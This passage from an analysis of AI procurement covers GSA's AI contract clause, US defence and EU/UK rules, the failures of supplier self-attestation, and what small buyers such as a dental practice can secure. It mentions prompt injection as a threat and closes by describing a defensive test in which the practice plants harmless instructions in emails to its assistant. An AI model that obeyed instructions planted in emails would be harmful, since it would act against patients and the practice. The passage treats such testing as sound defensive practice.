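More than 75 comments followed. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, describes two opposing complaints about flow-down. Nvidia argued that publishers of open models, who never see government data, couldn't comply and would drop out of government work. Palantir, which sells a platform that runs other companies' models, called it "fundamentally flawed and irrational" to hold a platform responsible for models it doesn't control, and asked GSA to withdraw the rule. BSA, a software trade group, wanted the clause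 limited to developers of language models. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, asked for a phased start.

Palantir has a point about control, since it can't retrain somebody else's model. But if neither the publisher nor the platform is responsible, the agency bears the risk, and it can't retrain the model either. The platform at least chooses the model, sets its permissions and can take it out of service, so a contract can hold the platform responsible for those decisions.

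GSA's final version moves some way in that direction. Flow-down now depends on whether a subcontractor handles government data, as Nvidia had asked. Contractors must pass the foreign-control rules on to publishers that release only a model's weights, but not to publishers of fully open models. GSA also capped the contractor's liability for shutdown costs after a termination for cause at 25% of the affected order. It broadened the right to suspend, which the June draft had allowed only until the contractor dealt with the performance problems.

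Commentators were mostly relieved. In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology calls the result a significant improvement but worries that officials could still use its language on objectivity to pressure a vendor. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, which represents technology companies, still sees terms that could keep them out of the market.

### Other public rules

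GSA wrote the clause to carry out M-25-22, the White House budget office's 2025 memorandum on buying AI, as Wiley explains in *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*. The memorandum applies to purchases that agencies began from October 2025. It directs agencies to include contract terms on the use of government data, dependence on one vendor, and regular monitoring of performance and risk. It also tells them to seek notice before a vendor adds new AI features, whereas GSA's clause allows the vendor seven days afterward. Agencies buying outside GSA's contracts have to write their own terms, so two agencies buying the same product may have different rights.

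The US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 creates an AI security programme for the Pentagon, but none of it binds a contractor until the Pentagon puts it into a contract. Section 1512 orders a department-wide policy on AI security, covering threats such as prompt injection, tampering with models and data leaks, within 180 days of the act becoming law in December 2025, a period that ended in June 2026. Section 1513 matters more to vendors because it orders a framework of cyber and physical security requirements for companies that develop or host AI for the department. The framework is to go into the department's purchasing rules, and a progress report to Congress was due in June 2026. Section 1533 sets up a team to assess the department's AI models, with a common method due by June 2027 and assessments of major systems due by January 2028.

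European public buyers can use the EU's model contractual clauses for AI, which a group of procurement specialists supported by the European Commission updated in March 2025. The clauses come in a full version for systems that are "high-risk" under the AI Act and a lighter version for other systems. They are voluntary, are designed to be attached to an ordinary contract, and don't cover acceptance, payment or liability. If the main contract doesn't cover these either, the buyer will have a vendor that has promised robustness and cybersecurity but has no deadline for proving them and faces no financial consequence under the contract for failing to.

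On testing, the UK government's voluntary AI Cyber Security Code of Practice is more useful to buyers than Procurement Policy Note 017 from 2025, which is mostly about openness, such as whether bidders used AI to write their bids. Under the code, developers should treat a major update as a new version and test its security again. They should also help customers evaluate changes, for example through preview access. A buyer can make the code binding by naming it in the contract. The government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* refers readers to MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP AI Exchange.

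### Why a signed promise isn't enough

CSET's *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (2024) draws lessons for AI from the US government's earlier cybersecurity purchasing rules, whose problems came largely from self-attestation and weak enforcement. From the end of 2017, defence contractors that held sensitive but unclassified information had to follow a NIST list of 110 requirements, but they mostly just declared that they did. In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general visited a sample of contractors and found that they didn't consistently take basic precautions, such as requiring more than a password to log in.

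A supplier's declaration can be badly wrong, as a later case shows. According to the Justice Department, the defence contractor MORSECORP reported a score of 104 in 2021, on a scale from −203 to 110. An outside consultant told the company in July 2022 that its real score was −142, but it didn't correct the figure until June 2023, after the government had served a subpoena. By then, the government had relied for more than two years on a score that was wrong by 246 points. MORSECORP paid $4.6 million in 2025 to settle.

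The Pentagon responded in 2019 by announcing a certification scheme with outside assessors. The scheme began to appear in contracts in November 2025, and in its first phase most contractors could still assess themselves.

GSA's clause still has some of the old weakness, since a contractor can show compliance with signed statements from its subcontractors. Its benchmark right is an improvement because an agency can run its own tests, but only if it has people and tests ready. As Zava puts it, without a test suite of your own "an evaluation window is just a countdown". The retailer should likewise name the employee who will order the tests, chase the deadlines and, if necessary, switch off the agent.

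### What a small buyer can still get

Suppose a dental practice with six staff wants an assistant that reads patients' emails and suggests appointments, for €40 a month. The vendor won't negotiate a contract for that amount, but the practice can compare what vendors publish and choose between them. The Illinois ARDC, which regulates lawyers in that state, expects providers of business-grade AI tools to publish independently verified audits. The Cloud Security Alliance advises customers to obtain the provider's audit report, look for gaps that matter to their own use, and raise them with the provider. A dentist can obtain the report and look for gaps in an afternoon.

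A buyer can ask for terms that the vendor already gives other customers. A company that sells to US agencies under GSA's clause has had to work out how to offer a new model alongside the old one, and doing the same for other customers may take little extra work. The buyer can also ask by email who outside the company last tested the product and when, how customers learn about flaws, how much notice they get before the model changes, and whether they may test their own account. Some vendors will answer in writing, and a written answer may carry some legal weight, depending on the country and the contract. A refusal is also useful to know about.

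A practice on a monthly subscription can leave in 30 days, a remedy that larger buyers sometimes give up in negotiations. A professional association or buying group may be able to get better terms for several hundred practices at once, or pay for one shared test.

The practice also controls its own settings. It can connect the assistant to the appointment book but not the treatment notes, and have the receptionist approve each reply. If the vendor's terms allow it, the practice can then spend an hour testing the assistant by sending itself emails with harmless planted instructions, and repeat the test whenever the vendor announces a new model.
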